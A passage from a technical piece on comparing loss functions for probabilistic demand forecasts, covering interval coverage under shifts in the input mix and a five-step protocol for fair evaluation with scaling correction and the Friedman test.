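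Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose volatile hours make up 80% of the total instead of half. The intervals with moved bounds then cover only 84%, but the scaled intervals still cover 90%, because their coverage was 90% in both kinds of hour. A loss that trains the network to produce the right pattern of widths also gives some protection against this kind of shift, which good average coverage alone does not.

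### A comparison worth running

To compare, say, the Gaussian NLL, β-NLL, the CRPS and the pinball loss on demand forecasts, one could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the records by date into periods for training, tuning, correction and testing, and repeat this with several test periods. A random split would hide the effect of shifts.
2. Use the same network for every loss apart from the output layer, and give each loss the same number of tuning trials. Fix the score that selects the settings in advance, and repeat the selection with a second score to see whether the ranking depends on it.
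3. Train each loss at least ten times on each split, with the same starting weights where possible. Compare the losses split by split, report every run, and add runs if the differences are no larger than the variation.
4. Convert every forecast into the same quantiles and calculate the pinball loss, the interval score and an approximate CRPS from them. Add the log score for networks that output a density.
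5. Apply the same scaling correction to every network, including a plain one with constant-width intervals, and calculate the interval score again along with the coverage and the ERT.

The equal tuning in step 2 matters because unequal treatment has already made some results hard to interpret, including Cataldo's on electricity prices and those of Mendes and colleagues on EUAT.

When a comparison covers several datasets, the dataset should be the unit of comparison, because many runs on one dataset provide little evidence about results on another. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) uses the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than expected by chance.

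If a loss leads only before correction, its advantage was the overall width of its intervals, which a user can match with any of the losses by correcting on some held-out data. If it still has a better interval score and a lower ERT after correction, it has helped the network learn which hours are hard to predict.
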